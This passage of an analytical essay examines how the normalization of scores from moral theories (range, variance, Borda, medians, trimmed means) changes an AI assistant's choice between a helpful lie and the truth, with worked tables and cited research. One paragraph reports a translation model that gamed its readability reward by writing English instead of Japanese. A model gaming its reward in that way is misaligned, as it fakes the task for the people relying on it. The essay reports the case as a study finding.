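Models with two-thirds of the credence put A first. Averaging the two utilitarian models gives scores of 8, 10 and 12 for A, B and C, a slight preference for C. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives this slight preference the same spread as a strong one. The average has a credence of 5/9 against the deontological model's 4/9, so C wins. A would win if the developer deleted the first utilitarian model and kept the other credences in proportion, so including that model makes A lose even though the model favours A.

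MacAskill and colleagues use these numbers to argue against a related procedure that also merges comparable theories before adding the ordinal ones. They instead normalize the two utilitarian models as a group, as in variance normalization, without averaging them, and A then wins. They endorse this version "very tentatively", but a developer with several utilitarian models has good reason to prefer it to averaging first.

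### Ranking a probability or cutting it in two

The two ways of making a classifier's probabilities ordinal, ranking them or dividing them at a cut-off, can lead to different choices. Suppose the deontological classifier gives a 0.4 probability that the helpful lie is permissible, 0.98 for the truthful offer, 0.99 for silence and 0.02 for the pointless lie. With plain Borda scores and equal credences, the weighted sums are:

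| Treatment of the probabilities | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ranking | 1 | 1 | 1 | −3 | Three-way tie |
| Cut-off at 0.3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −3 | Lie |
| Cut-off at 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 | Truth |
| Cut-off at 0.985 | 1 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Lie and silence tie |

The full ranking puts silence a whole step above the truthful offer, though their scores differ by only one percentage point. A cut-off at 0.5 avoids this, but it treats a score of 0.51 the same as 0.99 while forbidding an option that scores 0.49. With a cut-off at 0.3, the helpful lie counts as permitted, so the assistant lies unless its credence in deontology is 1.

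No statistical fact settles where the cut-off should be. A developer who sets it must weigh two mistakes, allowing a wrong act and forbidding an innocent one. If *W* is the cost of the first mistake and *F* the cost of the second, and the probabilities are well calibrated, expected cost is lowest when the system permits an act only if

probability of being permissible ≥ *W* / (*W* + *F*)

A cut-off of 0.5 therefore implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. If allowing a wrong act is nine times as bad as the other mistake, the cut-off should be 0.9. An ordinal theory doesn't include such ratios, so the developer has to supply them, and the ratio should probably differ between white lies and killings.

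How a developer turns a principle into a ranking can matter as much as the voting rule. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* describes a test of Borda voting on data from the Moral Machine experiment. The method seemed to work well on average, but the results depended heavily on how the ethical principles were formulated.

### Near-duplicate options

A Borda score counts options, so it depends on how finely they are divided. Suppose the assistant's list also includes three weaker versions of the helpful lie, with utilitarian scores of 90, 80 and 70. The deontological model classifies all three as forbidden.

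| Option | Utilitarian Borda score | Deontological Borda score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The original lie | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Three weaker lies | 4, 2, 0 | −2 each | 2, 0, −2 |
| (b) The truth plus an offer of help | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| (c) Silence | −4 | 5 | 1 |
| (d) A pointless lie | −6 | −2 | −8 |

With equal credences, the lie now beats the truth by 4 to 3. Nobody would choose the weaker lies, and neither model's assessment of (a) or (b) has changed. But the new options fall between (a) and (b) in the utilitarian ranking, so (a) is now four places above (b), more than half the number of options. The threshold credence in deontology rises from 0.333 to 0.533. Adding three slightly less helpful versions of the truth instead would have lowered it to 0.222.

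The mixed procedure is less sensitive in this case. The three weaker lies move its threshold only from 0.522 to 0.501, and the assistant lies with or without them. A language model that writes its own candidate replies will often produce several variations on one idea, so plain Borda scoring could give the idea with the most variations an advantage that doesn't come from any of the theories.

MacAskill and colleagues use a runaway trolley to show that the Borda rule's choice can depend on how options are counted. Sophie can do nothing, flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards one person, or push a large man in front of it. She divides her credence between utilitarianism and two Kantian theories, and the Borda rule selects flipping the switch. If she counts flipping it left and flipping it right as separate options, though both have the same effect, the rule selects doing nothing.

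They fix this with a measure that assigns each option a share, the same measure they use for variance normalization. An option's Borda score is then the total share of the options below it minus the total share of those above it. Flipping the switch left and flipping it right split a single share, so Sophie flips the switch whether flipping counts as one option or two.

In the assistant's case, the developer could give the four helpful lies a joint share of 1/4, or 1/16 each, and give each other option 1/4. The truth then wins by 0.75 to 0.44. The truth would still win however many weaker lies were on the list, because their shares could not add up to more than 1/4.

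Somebody has to set the shares. It is easy to recognize left and right on a switch as one option, but less obvious that a lie worth 100 and a lie worth 70 are one option, particularly to a utilitarian. If the helpful lies together get more than 8/17 of the total, about 47 per cent, and the rest is split equally, the lie wins again. Giving all seven options equal shares reproduces the original problem. Tarsney doubts that there is a natural measure that keeps the result from depending on irrelevant facts about the situation. A developer can at least group replies by what they do and fix the shares before seeing the scores, but the grouping is another decision that affects how much each theory counts.

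### Comparing options in pairs

Pairwise majority rules also use only rankings, but they compare options two at a time instead of counting places. One option beats another if the theories that prefer it have more total credence than the theories that prefer the other. An option that beats every alternative wins and is called a Condorcet winner.

The three weaker lies have no effect under a pairwise majority rule. At equal credences, the original lie and the truthful offer tie whether or not the weaker lies are on the list. If deontology has more credence, the truthful offer beats every other option, and if utilitarianism has more, the original lie does. With only two models, the rule follows the ranking of the one with more credence and uses the other's only to break ties, so it never finds a compromise between them.

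With three or more theories, there may be no Condorcet winner. MacAskill and colleagues describe a manager choosing between three job applicants under three theories, with credences of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. Applicant A beats B by 0.7 to 0.3, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4, and C beats A by 0.7 to 0.3. The Simpson–Kramer method, a common way to break such cycles, picks the option whose worst defeat is smallest. In this example, both it and the Borda rule pick C.

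MacAskill and colleagues mainly object that raising the credence in a theory can lead to a choice that the theory ranks lower. In their example, a military commander has four plans and credence in five theories, and the Simpson–Kramer method picks plan D. New arguments then raise her credence in the strictest theory from 1/16 to 1/4, while her other credences keep their proportions. The method now picks plan B, which the strictest theory ranks below D. The economist Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner can have this problem. The Borda rule never has it, and in this example it moves from plan A, which the strictest theory ranks last, to plan D, which that theory ranks second.

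Tarsney nevertheless prefers a pairwise rule, the McKelvey uncovered set, which eliminates an option only if some rival beats it and does at least as well against every other option. He argues that the rule mostly escapes this objection. It also doesn't impose equal steps between ranks, but it often leaves several options. In the four-option example with equal credences, it eliminates silence and the pointless lie, so the developer still needs another way to choose between the helpful lie and the truth.

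## How the choice of normalization changes each theory's effective weight

In the four-option example, with both credences at 0.5, the assistant lies when it uses raw scores or variance normalization, but tells the truth when it uses range normalization or Borda scores. The credences stay the same, so the difference comes from each theory's effective weight, which is its influence on the combined verdict after scaling. A developer who wants to compare effective weights can quantify them in more than one reasonable way.

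### Influence on one choice and influence over the whole list

The gap share measures a theory's influence on the choice between two named options. For each theory, take the difference between the two scaled scores, ignore its sign, and multiply it by the theory's credence. A theory's gap share is its part of the total. If *p* is the credence in deontology, *d* the scaled deontological gap and *u* the scaled utilitarian gap, then

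deontology's gap share = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *u*)

When the theories disagree about the two options, the one with more than half of the total wins. The threshold credence is therefore the credence at which deontology's gap share is exactly one half. At that point *p* × *d* = (1 − *p*) × *u*, so *p* / (1 − *p*) = *u* / *d*. Writing *r* for *u* / *d*, the scaled utilitarian gap divided by the scaled deontological gap, and solving for *p* gives

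threshold credence = *r* / (1 + *r*)

For the lie (a) and the truthful offer (b), the raw gaps are 90 and 1, so *r* is 90 and the threshold is 90/91, or 0.989. If the theories agree on which of two options is better, no threshold exists, because the choice is the same at every credence.

The spread share measures influence over the whole list. It replaces each theory's gap with the standard deviation of its scaled scores over all the options:

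deontology's spread share = *p* × σ_D / (*p* × σ_D + (1 − *p*) × σ_U)

The table gives both measures for the four-option example with credences of 0.5.

| Scaling | Threshold credence in deontology | Deontology's share of the gap between (a) and (b) | Deontology's share of the spread | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 0.989 | 1% | 1% | Lie |
| Range | 0.474 | 53% | 55% | Truth |
| Variance | 0.522 | 48% | 50% | Lie |
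| Borda | 0.333 | 67% | 47% | Truth |

A developer could publish the same credences for all four systems, although deontology's share of the gap runs from 1 to 67 per cent.

Whether theories have equal weight depends on how weight is measured. Variance normalization, which *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* defends as giving theories "equal say", makes each theory's share of the total spread equal to its credence. But if a developer measures weight by the distance from the best option to the worst, range normalization gives deontology exactly 50 per cent, while variance normalization gives it 45 per cent.

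With Borda scores, deontology has more influence than utilitarianism as measured by the gap between (a) and (b), but less as measured by the standard deviation. The gap is one step out of three in the utilitarian ranking but covers the whole deontological scale, so deontology contributes two-thirds of the combined gap. The standard deviation also includes the options at the bottom of the list. The utilitarian Borda scores run from 3 to −3 and the deontological ones only from 2 to −2, so deontology contributes slightly less than half of the combined spread.

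The gap share is the better guide to a particular decision, since it determines which theory prevails. Suppose again that the utilitarian network wrongly scores the pointless lie at −900. After range normalization, deontology's share of the gap between (a) and (b) jumps from 53 to 92 per cent while its share of the spread stays at 55, so a developer who monitored only the spread share would miss the change. But each pair of options has its own gap share. Deontology has no share of the gap between the truthful offer and silence, for example, because it permits both. The spread share is therefore a more convenient summary for a system that faces many different choices.

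MEC multiplies each theory's scores by its credence, so making the scores 100 times larger has the same effect as making the odds on that theory 100 times larger. Range normalization with a credence of 0.5 in deontology gives the four options the same ranking as the raw scores with a credence of 100/101, or about 0.990. An observer who saw only the assistant's choices could not tell whether its designer was evenly divided between the theories or almost certain of deontology.

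### Stated weights in published indexes

Statisticians have studied the same problem in composite indicators, which combine several variables into one score for a country or a university. The Human Development Index, for example, combines life expectancy, education and income. Developers often set the weights by asking experts to distribute 100 tokens among the variables, giving more to the more important ones.

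In *Ratings and rankings*, Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) compared such weights with each variable's actual influence on the index. Their measure, the main effect, is the fraction by which the index's variance would fall on average if a variable were held fixed. If the index varies linearly with the variable, the main effect is the square of their correlation.

The paper introduces the problem with a university dean who wants publications, teaching and administrative work to count equally, and so gives their scores equal weight. Suppose the three scores are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 and the others a variance of 1. Publications then have a main effect of 7/9 and each of the others has 1/9, so publications count seven times as much as teaching. (The paper prints 1/63 for the others, but its own formula gives 1/9.)

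The dean could correct this by dividing each score by its standard deviation. Most index developers instead use range normalization, which scales scores from 0 to 1 but generally leaves their variances unequal. Paruolo and colleagues see drawbacks in both methods. Dividing by the standard deviation handles extreme scores poorly, and it makes one year's index hard to compare with the next if the mean and standard deviation change. A rescaling that preserves the ratios between gaps in scores generally can't equalize both the ranges and the variances.

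In the published indexes, a variable's influence can differ greatly from its stated weight. In the Times Higher Education Supplement's 2008 university ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20 per cent but only 9 per cent of the total influence. In the 2009 Human Development Index, school enrolment had a weight of 1/9 and income a weight of 1/3, yet their main effects were 0.81 and 0.84. (Main effects can add up to more than 1 when variables are correlated.) Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic" in cases like this, where countries that do well on one variable tend to do well on the others.

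Effective weights can closely match the assigned ones. The 2010 version of the same index gave equal weight to health, education and income, and their main effects were similar, between 0.84 and 0.90. That version multiplied the three scores, but adding them would have balanced the index just as well because the scores had similar variances and correlations.

### When theories agree or conflict

Equal variances don't guarantee equal influence if some theories tend to agree. Suppose the dean has standardized all three scores, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 with each other but not at all with publications. The main effects are then 0.66 each for teaching and administration and 0.23 for publications. Similarly, if an AI system gives three theories equal credence, deontology and virtue ethics correlate at 0.7, and utilitarianism is independent of both, the combined score correlates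 much more strongly with each of the first two than with utilitarianism.

This may be fair, since two theories that condemn the same act have two-thirds of the credence between them, and one would expect their shared judgement to prevail more often. But it is a fault if the models agree for a reason unrelated to the theories. An and Du used a single language model to label their dilemmas for all three theories, so a bias in that model could enter all three sets of labels, and the weighted sum would then include the same mistake three times.

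Negative correlations between components can move their effective weights even further from their assigned weights. The Sustainable Society Index gave a weight of 2/7 to each of two components, the sustainable use of resources and a "sustainable world". Holding the use of resources fixed would have removed about two-thirds of the variance of the index, compared with less than a tenth for the other component. Paruolo and colleagues attribute the difference to negative correlations between the components.

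The term "effective weight" itself comes from work on test scores by Stanley and Wang around 1970, and their definition takes correlation into account. For a theory with credence Cᵢ and scaled scores *x*ᵢ, and with *y* as the weighted sum,

effective weight = Cov(Cᵢ × *x*ᵢ, *y*) / Var(*y*)

The theories' effective weights add up to 1. In the four-option example, the utilitarian and deontological scores have a correlation of −0.51, mainly because the most beneficial option is a lie. At equal credences, deontology's effective weight on this definition is −0.6 per cent with raw scores, 69 per cent with range normalization, 50 per cent with variance normalization and 44 per cent with Borda scores.

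The negative figure means that, among the four options, those with higher combined scores tend to have lower deontological scores. Deontology still adds half a point to each honest option, but the utilitarian scores outweigh this and mostly favour the other options. The figure for range normalization is higher than deontology's 55 per cent share of the spread because the conflict between the theories subtracts the same amount from both contributions, which reduces the smaller one by a larger proportion. Paruolo and colleagues reject this definition for their own purposes, since a negative number can't be a share of the variance. A developer can still use a negative figure as a warning that the combined verdict tends to go against one of the theories.

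Adjusting the credences is unlikely to correct the effects of correlation. Paruolo and colleagues calculated the weights that would give each variable its stated importance in five indexes, and in four of them at least one weight had to be negative. Becker, Saisana and colleagues (2017), in *Weights and importance in composite indicators*, also found that a negative weight would be needed in an index of how well countries govern their oil, gas and mining industries. One of its four components, reporting practices, had a weight of 0.4 and the others had 0.2 each, but reporting practices had only 30 per cent of the influence and one of the others had 28 per cent. To reach the stated shares, reporting practices would have needed a weight of 1.30 and that other component a weight of −0.46. A negative credence makes no sense, since it would raise an option's overall score when the theory gave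 the option a lower score.

When Becker and colleagues allowed only positive weights, nearly all the weight went to reporting practices. The other three components had weights close to zero, but each still had between 18 and 26 per cent of the influence. Any measure based on correlation would likewise make a theory with zero credence appear influential if its scores resembled those of a theory with high credence, even though deleting it would change nothing.

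Becker and colleagues split each component's influence on the index into two parts. They predict the component's scores from those of all the others, then measure how much of the index's variation is explained by the part the prediction misses. The rest of the component's main effect comes from correlation. A developer could do the same with the scores of framework-tuned models over a large set of dilemmas. If nearly all of a theory's influence came from correlation, changing its credence would make little difference to the verdicts.

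### The same effect in the training of language models

Unequal spreads can also distort training when a developer adds up the scores of several reward models. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, a language model writes several answers to one prompt, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. With several rewards, the usual method adds them and then standardizes the total. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that the rewards with the largest variance then dominate the training signal. If two uncorrelated rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, their correlations with the signal are 0.20 and 0.98.

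They trained small language models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward had the larger spread. Under the usual method, Llama-3.2-3B's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90, while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case it wrote an easy English sentence instead of a Japanese one and scored 0.99 for readability in Japanese. A judge model preferred its translations to those of the untrained model only 35.6 per cent of the time.

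Ichihara and colleagues then standardized each reward within each group of answers before adding them, which is a form of variance normalization. Uncorrelated rewards then have equal correlations with the signal, whatever their original scales. Accuracy rose slightly to 0.66, readability rose to 0.69, and the judge preferred the new translations 68.8 per cent of the time. The other two models they tried in Japanese also did best with this method. The verdicts come from a single judge model. Accuracy and readability are not moral theories, but the same arithmetic applies to framework-tuned models.

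*DVAO* (2026) proposes a training method that gives more weight to rewards with high variance within a group, on the grounds that low variance is mostly noise. It reports better results on mathematics and tool use. If a classifier scores two permissible replies at 0.98 and 0.99, the same reasoning would count against stretching that difference to match the spread of other theories' scores.

### The firefighting robot

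A large difference in scale can let a theory with very little credence decide the outcome. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a small robot that assists a fire brigade. The robot reaches a smoke-filled hallway in a burning building about five minutes before the firefighters can, and it has time for only one of two rooms. The room on the right is burning, and through its open door the robot sees a collapsed person who will die unless the robot controls the flames. The room on the left has four registered residents, and its door is closed. There is a 50 per cent chance that they are still inside, and the robot could break down the door just in time for the firefighters to save them.

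Under the utilitarian theory, the robot should choose the left room, where it can expect to save two people instead of one. Under the deontological theory, it must save a person it can see in immediate danger, so it should choose the right room. The utilitarian theory has the higher credence because most of the people the robot serves are utilitarians.

| | Utilitarianism (credence 0.99) | Deontology (credence 0.01) | Weighted sum |
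|---|---|---|---|
| Left room | −1 | −10,000 | −100.99 |
| Right room | −2 | −1,000 | −11.98 |

Under MEC, the robot goes right. Weighted by credence, the deontological gap of 9,000 contributes 90 in favour of going right, and the utilitarian gap of 1 contributes 0.99 in favour of going left, so deontology's share of the total is about 98.9 per cent. Its threshold credence is 1/9,001, so the robot would go left only if its credence in deontology were below about 0.011 per cent.

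Range normalization reverses the choice. Each theory now gives 1 to the room it ranks higher and 0 to the other, so the left room wins by 0.99 to 0.01 and deontology's share of the gap falls to 1 per cent. Variance normalization and Borda scores give the same result, as they do in any choice between two options.

Szabo and colleagues reject this solution. They hold that one cannot simply normalize away such differences in magnitude, because the large numbers represent the force of an obligation, as with the absolute ban on torture. Some utilitarian views about the distant future also produce enormous scores. Szabo and colleagues' formal framework assumes that the theories' scores are already on a common scale. Two sets of scores then carry the same information only if multiplying every theory's scores by the same positive number turns one set into the other. Range normalization uses a different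 multiplier for each theory, so on this assumption it destroys information.

Whether they are right depends on where the 9,000 comes from. If it measures how much more is at stake on the deontological theory, normalization misrepresents the case, but if it is an artefact of the deontological model's training, the 98.9 per cent is too. Szabo and colleagues chose their numbers to resemble examples in the philosophical literature and do not specify how a system would obtain them.

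Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, gives a case that makes normalization look worse. Someone has a credence of one third in Kantian deontology and two thirds in utilitarianism, and can avoid a trivial awkwardness only by lying. Deontology scores honesty at 10 and the lie at −100, while utilitarianism scores them at 1 and 2. Without normalization, MEC recommends honesty, which has an expected score of 4 against −32 for the lie. Deontology's share of the gap is 98.2 per cent, almost the same as in the robot's case. After any of the three normalizations, the lie wins by two to one, although its benefit is tiny even by utilitarian standards. Baker concludes that normalization prevents low-credence theories from dominating, but only by making MEC insensitive to stakes, and finds this unacceptable. Someone who wants the robot to go left and this person to be honest needs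 a rule that responds to both credence and stakes.

### Trimmed means and medians

Szabo and colleagues adapt such a rule from statistics, the trimmed mean, which discards extreme values before averaging so that they don't distort the result. For each option, their version ranks the theories by score. It removes whole theories from the bottom as long as the combined credence of those removed is at most *k*, then does the same from the top. The option's score is the credence-weighted average of the remaining theories' scores. With *k* at 0.1, the rule removes deontology from both of the robot's options. Only the utilitarian scores of −1 and −2 remain, so the robot goes left.

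A developer who implements this should divide by the total credence of the remaining theories. The formal definition omits that step, although the worked example includes it. Without it, an option that scores −10 under every remaining theory would get a combined score of −9 if the rule had removed a theory with a credence of 0.1, and −10 if it had removed none.

The highest median rule is the limiting case of trimming. It gives each option its credence-weighted median score, so theories that score the option lower than the median hold no more than half the credence, and so do theories that score it higher. The medians in the robot example are also −1 and −2.

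To compare the rules, Szabo and colleagues define fanaticism formally. A group of theories is dominant if the combined ranking of the options matches the group's own ranking and the remaining theories alone would produce a different one. A rule is *k*-fanatical if, for any existing theories and options, one can add a dominant group of theories with a total credence of at most *k*.

They prove that MEC is *k*-fanatical for every *k*, however small, by showing how to build a dominant theory. In the robot example, if the robot starts with utilitarianism alone, the sums are −1 and −2. The larger of these, ignoring signs, is 2, and doubling it and adding 1 gives 5. A new theory with a credence of 0.01 then gives the left room a score of 5 / 0.01 = 500 and the right room twice that, 1,000. Multiplied by the credence, these scores become 5 and 10, a gap too large for utilitarianism to overcome.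 The new sums are 4.01 and 8.02, so the robot goes right. The same method works for a smaller credence, but the scores must be larger.

Szabo and colleagues also prove that a trimmed mean is fanatical only for credences above its limit *k*, and that the highest median is not fanatical for any credence below one half. These results are weaker than they may sound. Because the definition requires that a small group *can always* become dominant, one case in which it can't is enough to clear a rule. The proof for the median uses a single theory and two options. It does not show that a theory with low credence never decides the outcome. An invented example with three theories shows that it can:

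| | Credence | Option X | Option Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory A | 0.4 | 10 | 8 |
| Theory B | 0.4 | 2 | 1 |
| Theory C | 0.2 | 5 | 6 |
| Median | | 5 | 6 |
| Weighted sum | | 5.8 | 4.8 |

The median selects Y, although X scores higher under theories with 80 per cent of the credence. Theory C determines the result because its scores are in the middle. A trimmed mean with *k* at 0.4 also selects Y, since it removes the scores from A and B and keeps only those from C.

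Szabo and colleagues acknowledge that the median has another drawback. If one theory has more than half the credence, the median ignores the others, however much is at stake according to them. With two theories, it therefore follows whichever has more credence, and the threshold is always 0.5. In Baker's case, it recommends the lie. In the four-option example with a credence of 0.51 in deontology, the truthful offer ties with silence, because the median doesn't use the utilitarian scores even to break a tie. Szabo and colleagues suggest moderate trimming is probably the best compromise between sensitivity to stakes and to credence. In Baker's case, trimming with any limit below one third would keep both theories and still recommend honesty.

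None of this helps when the scores have no common scale. Trimming and medians need even more comparability than MEC does, because they sort the theories' scores for each option and so compare the levels of the scores as well as the differences between options. Adding 10 to both of theory C's scores in the table doesn't change how C ranks the options or the difference between the weighted sums. But the medians become 10 for X and 8 for Y, which reverses the choice. A developer whose models have unrelated scales would have to normalize the scores before trimming them, which includes choosing a zero point, and defend both the normalization and the trimming.

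### What a developer would have to report

Readers can't tell how much each theory counts from published credences alone. A developer would also have to report the scaling rule, including any cut-off applied to a classifier's probabilities, and the reference set the rule uses. The assistant's Borda threshold rose from 0.333 to 0.533 when its list included three weaker lies, so "Borda scores with equal credences" is an incomplete description.

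The developer could publish threshold credences for a few named conflicts, which would make the effect visible to people who don't follow the statistics. For the four-option example, the developer could write that with range normalization over these four replies, the assistant lies to avert the loss if its credence in deontology is below 0.474. Readers could compare that figure with how much support they think deontology should need before it prevents the lie. If credences vary with the action, as Szabo and Modgil propose, one threshold is not enough and the developer would have to publish the credences for each option.

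It is also worth reporting the thresholds under the rejected normalizations, to show whether the choice matters. The assistant lies under all three normalizations when the credence in deontology is 0.2, and tells the truth under all three when it is 0.6. Between 0.333 and 0.522, a range that includes equal credences, the result depends on which normalization the developer chose.

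## The options over which scores are normalized

In the four-option example, every normalization was computed over the four replies the assistant could send. A developer could instead score a large collection of options once, compute each theory's range or standard deviation from it, and use those figures in every later decision. MacAskill and colleagues, borrowing terms from Amartya Sen, call a normalization narrow if it covers only the options in the decision at hand and broad if it covers all conceivable options. A fixed collection is a practical substitute for broad normalization.

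### How much a decision matters

Normalizing the range within one decision gave a white lie the same weight as a lie that saves a life, and the other narrow rules also discard information about how much a decision matters. If the utilitarian scores in the four-option example were a thousandth as large, their range and standard deviation would shrink by the same factor and their ranks would stay the same, so the assistant's choice under each of the three rules would not change.

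Bogosian designed his procedure to avoid this. Takeshita and colleagues explain that he wanted to divide each theory's scores by their standard deviation over a "general set" of actions, so that the result would reflect whether an action is important by that theory's own standards.

In an invented example, the utilitarian scores have a standard deviation of 30 over a large fixed set of options. The deontological model forbids a fifth of these options, so its scores have a standard deviation of 0.4. The table compares a lie with the truth when these are the only two options available. After normalization, a permitted option always scores 2.5 (1 / 0.4) higher than a forbidden one on the deontological model, while the utilitarian gap depends on how much good the lie does.

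| Utilitarian benefit of the lie | Normalized utilitarian gap | Threshold credence in deontology, fixed set | Threshold credence, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (spares a moment's disappointment) | 0.007 | 0.003 | 0.5 |
| 90 (averts a large loss) | 3 | 0.545 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 (saves a life) | 333 | 0.993 | 0.5 |

With the fixed set, a tiny credence in deontology is enough to rule out the white lie, while only near-certainty rules out the lie that saves a life. Many people would find that sensible, but the threshold differs between the two cases only because the utilitarian scores do. A classifier that gives 0 to every forbidden act has the same gap for a white lie as for a fraud that ruins someone, so deontology gets no extra weight in the decisions that a deontologist considers gravest. Normalizing over a fixed set preserves information about stakes only if the model's original scores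 contain it.

Even a ranking can give some information about stakes if the reference set is large. In the version of the Borda score that uses shares, the whole set has a total share of 1. If the utilitarian ranking places 40 per cent of the set between the helpful lie and the truth, their utilitarian scores differ by 0.8. If it places 0.3 per cent between a white lie and the truth, their scores differ by 0.006. The deontological gap is 1 in both cases, so the threshold is 0.444 for the helpful lie and 0.006 for the white lie.

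### The case for using only the options at hand

MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless prefer the narrow version, though they say they are not confident. Their main practical reason is that it is easier to use. Applying the Borda rule broadly requires knowing roughly where an option ranks among all possible options, which nobody knows, while the options in a particular decision are much easier to survey. They also think only the narrow version offers a principled solution to "infectious incomparability", the worry that a little credence in a theory that cannot compare some options would leave the combined ranking unable to compare options too.

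The practical reason is weaker for a machine. A developer doesn't need to score every conceivable option, and once she has trained her models, scoring ten thousand actions in advance takes little compute. It is harder for her to decide which actions to include.

*Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* disagrees with the book and argues against narrow rules. MacAskill and Ord co-wrote both works, and the book's chapter on variance draws heavily on the article, so the disagreement suggests that the question is finely balanced. The article's objection is that every narrow rule can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A when each pair is offered separately, though it doesn't treat this as necessarily decisive.

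Sepielli had already objected that Lockhart's narrow rule compares the same two theories inconsistently. A gap on one theory may count for more than a gap on the other under one list of options, and the same gap may count for less under a different list. MacAskill and colleagues give the same reply as they gave to the objection about stakes, which is that the normalized scores of incomparable theories don't represent how the theories compare. That deals with the inconsistent comparisons, but not with a complaint about the choices themselves.

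### Deleting an option that neither theory favours

A choice rule satisfies Contraction Consistency if removing options never changes which ones are best, as long as all the best ones remain. Narrow rules violate this condition. MacAskill and colleagues show this with the manager who must choose among three job applicants. Under the Borda rule, applicant C comes first and B comes last. If A becomes unavailable, B beats C by 0.6 to 0.4.

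Applicant A was at least one theory's first choice, but an option that ranks last or joint last on every theory can also change which of the others is selected. In the four-option example, the utilitarian model ranks the pointless lie (d) last, and the deontological model ranks it joint last with the helpful lie (a). With all four options and equal credences, variance normalization selected (a) over the truthful offer (b), because the utilitarian model favoured (a) by 2.18 and the deontological model favoured (b) by only 2.00. Without (d), those gaps are 2.06 and 2.12, so the assistant tells the truth.

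Deleting (d) changes both standard deviations in deontology's favour. The deontological one falls from 0.5 to 0.47, because one forbidden option and two permitted ones remain. The utilitarian one rises from 41.3 to 43.7, because the deletion removes one of three low scores that were close together.

The table gives the threshold credence in deontology for the choice between (a) and (b).

| Options on the list | Range | Variance | Borda |
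|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.474 | 0.522 | 0.333 |
| Without the pointless lie (d) | 0.486 | 0.493 | 0.400 |
| Without silence (c) | 0.474 | 0.485 | 0.400 |
| Only (a) and (b) | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

At equal credences, deleting (d) changes the verdict only under variance normalization, but it moves the threshold under every rule, so it would change each rule's verdict at some credence. Under variance normalization, the verdict changes only if the credence in deontology is between 0.493 and 0.522. This band is narrow, but it can be much wider. When the utilitarian network wrongly scored (d) at −900, the threshold was 0.099, and deleting (d) would raise it to 0.493.

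A developer could easily delete such an option without expecting any effect. Suppose the assistant drafts four replies, normalizes their scores, and then discards any reply that a safety filter rejects. The developer might move the filter before the scoring step to avoid scoring replies that will never be sent. The filter would then remove the pointless lie before normalization, and the assistant would stop telling the helpful lie.

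Giving each option a share of a fixed total, as MacAskill and colleagues propose for duplicates, does not solve this problem. The pointless lie isn't a duplicate, since the utilitarian model scores it 100 points below the helpful lie. If it is removed, its share must still be redistributed among the remaining options.

MacAskill and colleagues are unsure how serious the violation is. One reason to require Contraction Consistency is that voters in an election can exploit a rule that violates it by misreporting their preferences. If the theory that ranks the applicants A, B, C were recorded as ranking them B, A, C, the Borda rule would select the theory's second choice instead of its last. MacAskill and colleagues answer that theories aren't agents and can't conceal their rankings. That is true, but whoever writes the list of options can also change the result without altering any score or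 credence. In many AI systems, a language model writes that list by drafting its own candidate replies.

### Choosing a fixed set

Normalizing over a fixed set of options removes the problem for most theories. Each theory's standard deviation is then the same in every decision, so an option's weighted sum doesn't depend on which other options are available, and deleting (d) cannot reorder (a) and (b). The problem remains for theories whose score for an option depends on the alternatives. For example, a deontologist might permit a lie that averts a disaster only if no truthful reply would avert it.

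That exception is one reason *Statistical normalization methods* rejects the set of all conceivable options, in which an option of this kind has no single score. The article instead takes the range or variance of scores within each list of options the decision-maker might face, then averages the results, weighting each list by its prior probability.

Averaging within lists also avoids the mistake of pooling all the scores in a log of past decisions. Suppose the utilitarian model scores two replies to a hospital at 1,000 and 1,010, and two replies to an office at 0 and 10. The standard deviation is 5 within each decision but about 500 across all four scores. The difference of 1,000 between the hospital and the office inflates the pooled figure, although the assistant never has to choose between a reply to one and a reply to the other. Normalizing by the pooled figure would give utilitarianism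 a hundredth of the influence it has when normalized by the average.

Which options are in the set can matter more than whether scores are normalized by range or by variance. Suppose the deontological standard deviation stays at 0.4, while the utilitarian standard deviation is 3 over a log of routine office requests and 3,000 over a log of medical emergencies. The threshold for the helpful lie is then 0.923 with the office log and 0.012 with the medical log.

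Collections of moral dilemmas are a convenient but unrepresentative source of options. In An and Du's dilemmas, each theory favours one of two actions, so a deontological model that followed their labels would forbid half the actions. An everyday log might contain one forbidden option in a hundred. Variance normalization gives rare prohibitions more weight, so each prohibition would count about five times as much if the scores were normalized over the log instead of the dilemmas, even though the deontological theory is the same. The developer has to defend her choice of collection as she would defend her credences, but users are less likely to notice the collection's effect.

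### With two options, every narrow rule is a vote

When there are only two options, range normalization, variance normalization and Borda scores all produce a credence-weighted vote. To prove this, suppose a theory gives its preferred option a score of *x* and the other a score of *y*, with *x* greater than *y*.

- Range normalization gives a gap of (*x* − *y*) / (*x* − *y*) = 1.
- For variance normalization, both scores lie (*x* − *y*) / 2 from their mean, so that distance is the standard deviation and the gap is 2.
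- The Borda scores are 1 and −1, so the gap is 2.

The values of *x* and *y* cancel out every time. Each theory that has a preference gets the same gap, *g*, which is 1 for range normalization and 2 for the other two rules. If the theories that prefer option A have a total credence of *S*_A, and those that prefer B have *S*_B, then

EC(A) − EC(B) = *g* × (*S*_A − *S*_B)

Option A wins if and only if *S*_A is larger, so MEC becomes a majority vote weighted by credence. With two theories, the option favored by the theory with more credence always wins, as it would under My Favorite Theory. Bogosian's mixed procedure gives the same result, because dividing Borda scores of 1 and −1 by their standard deviation, 1, leaves them unchanged.

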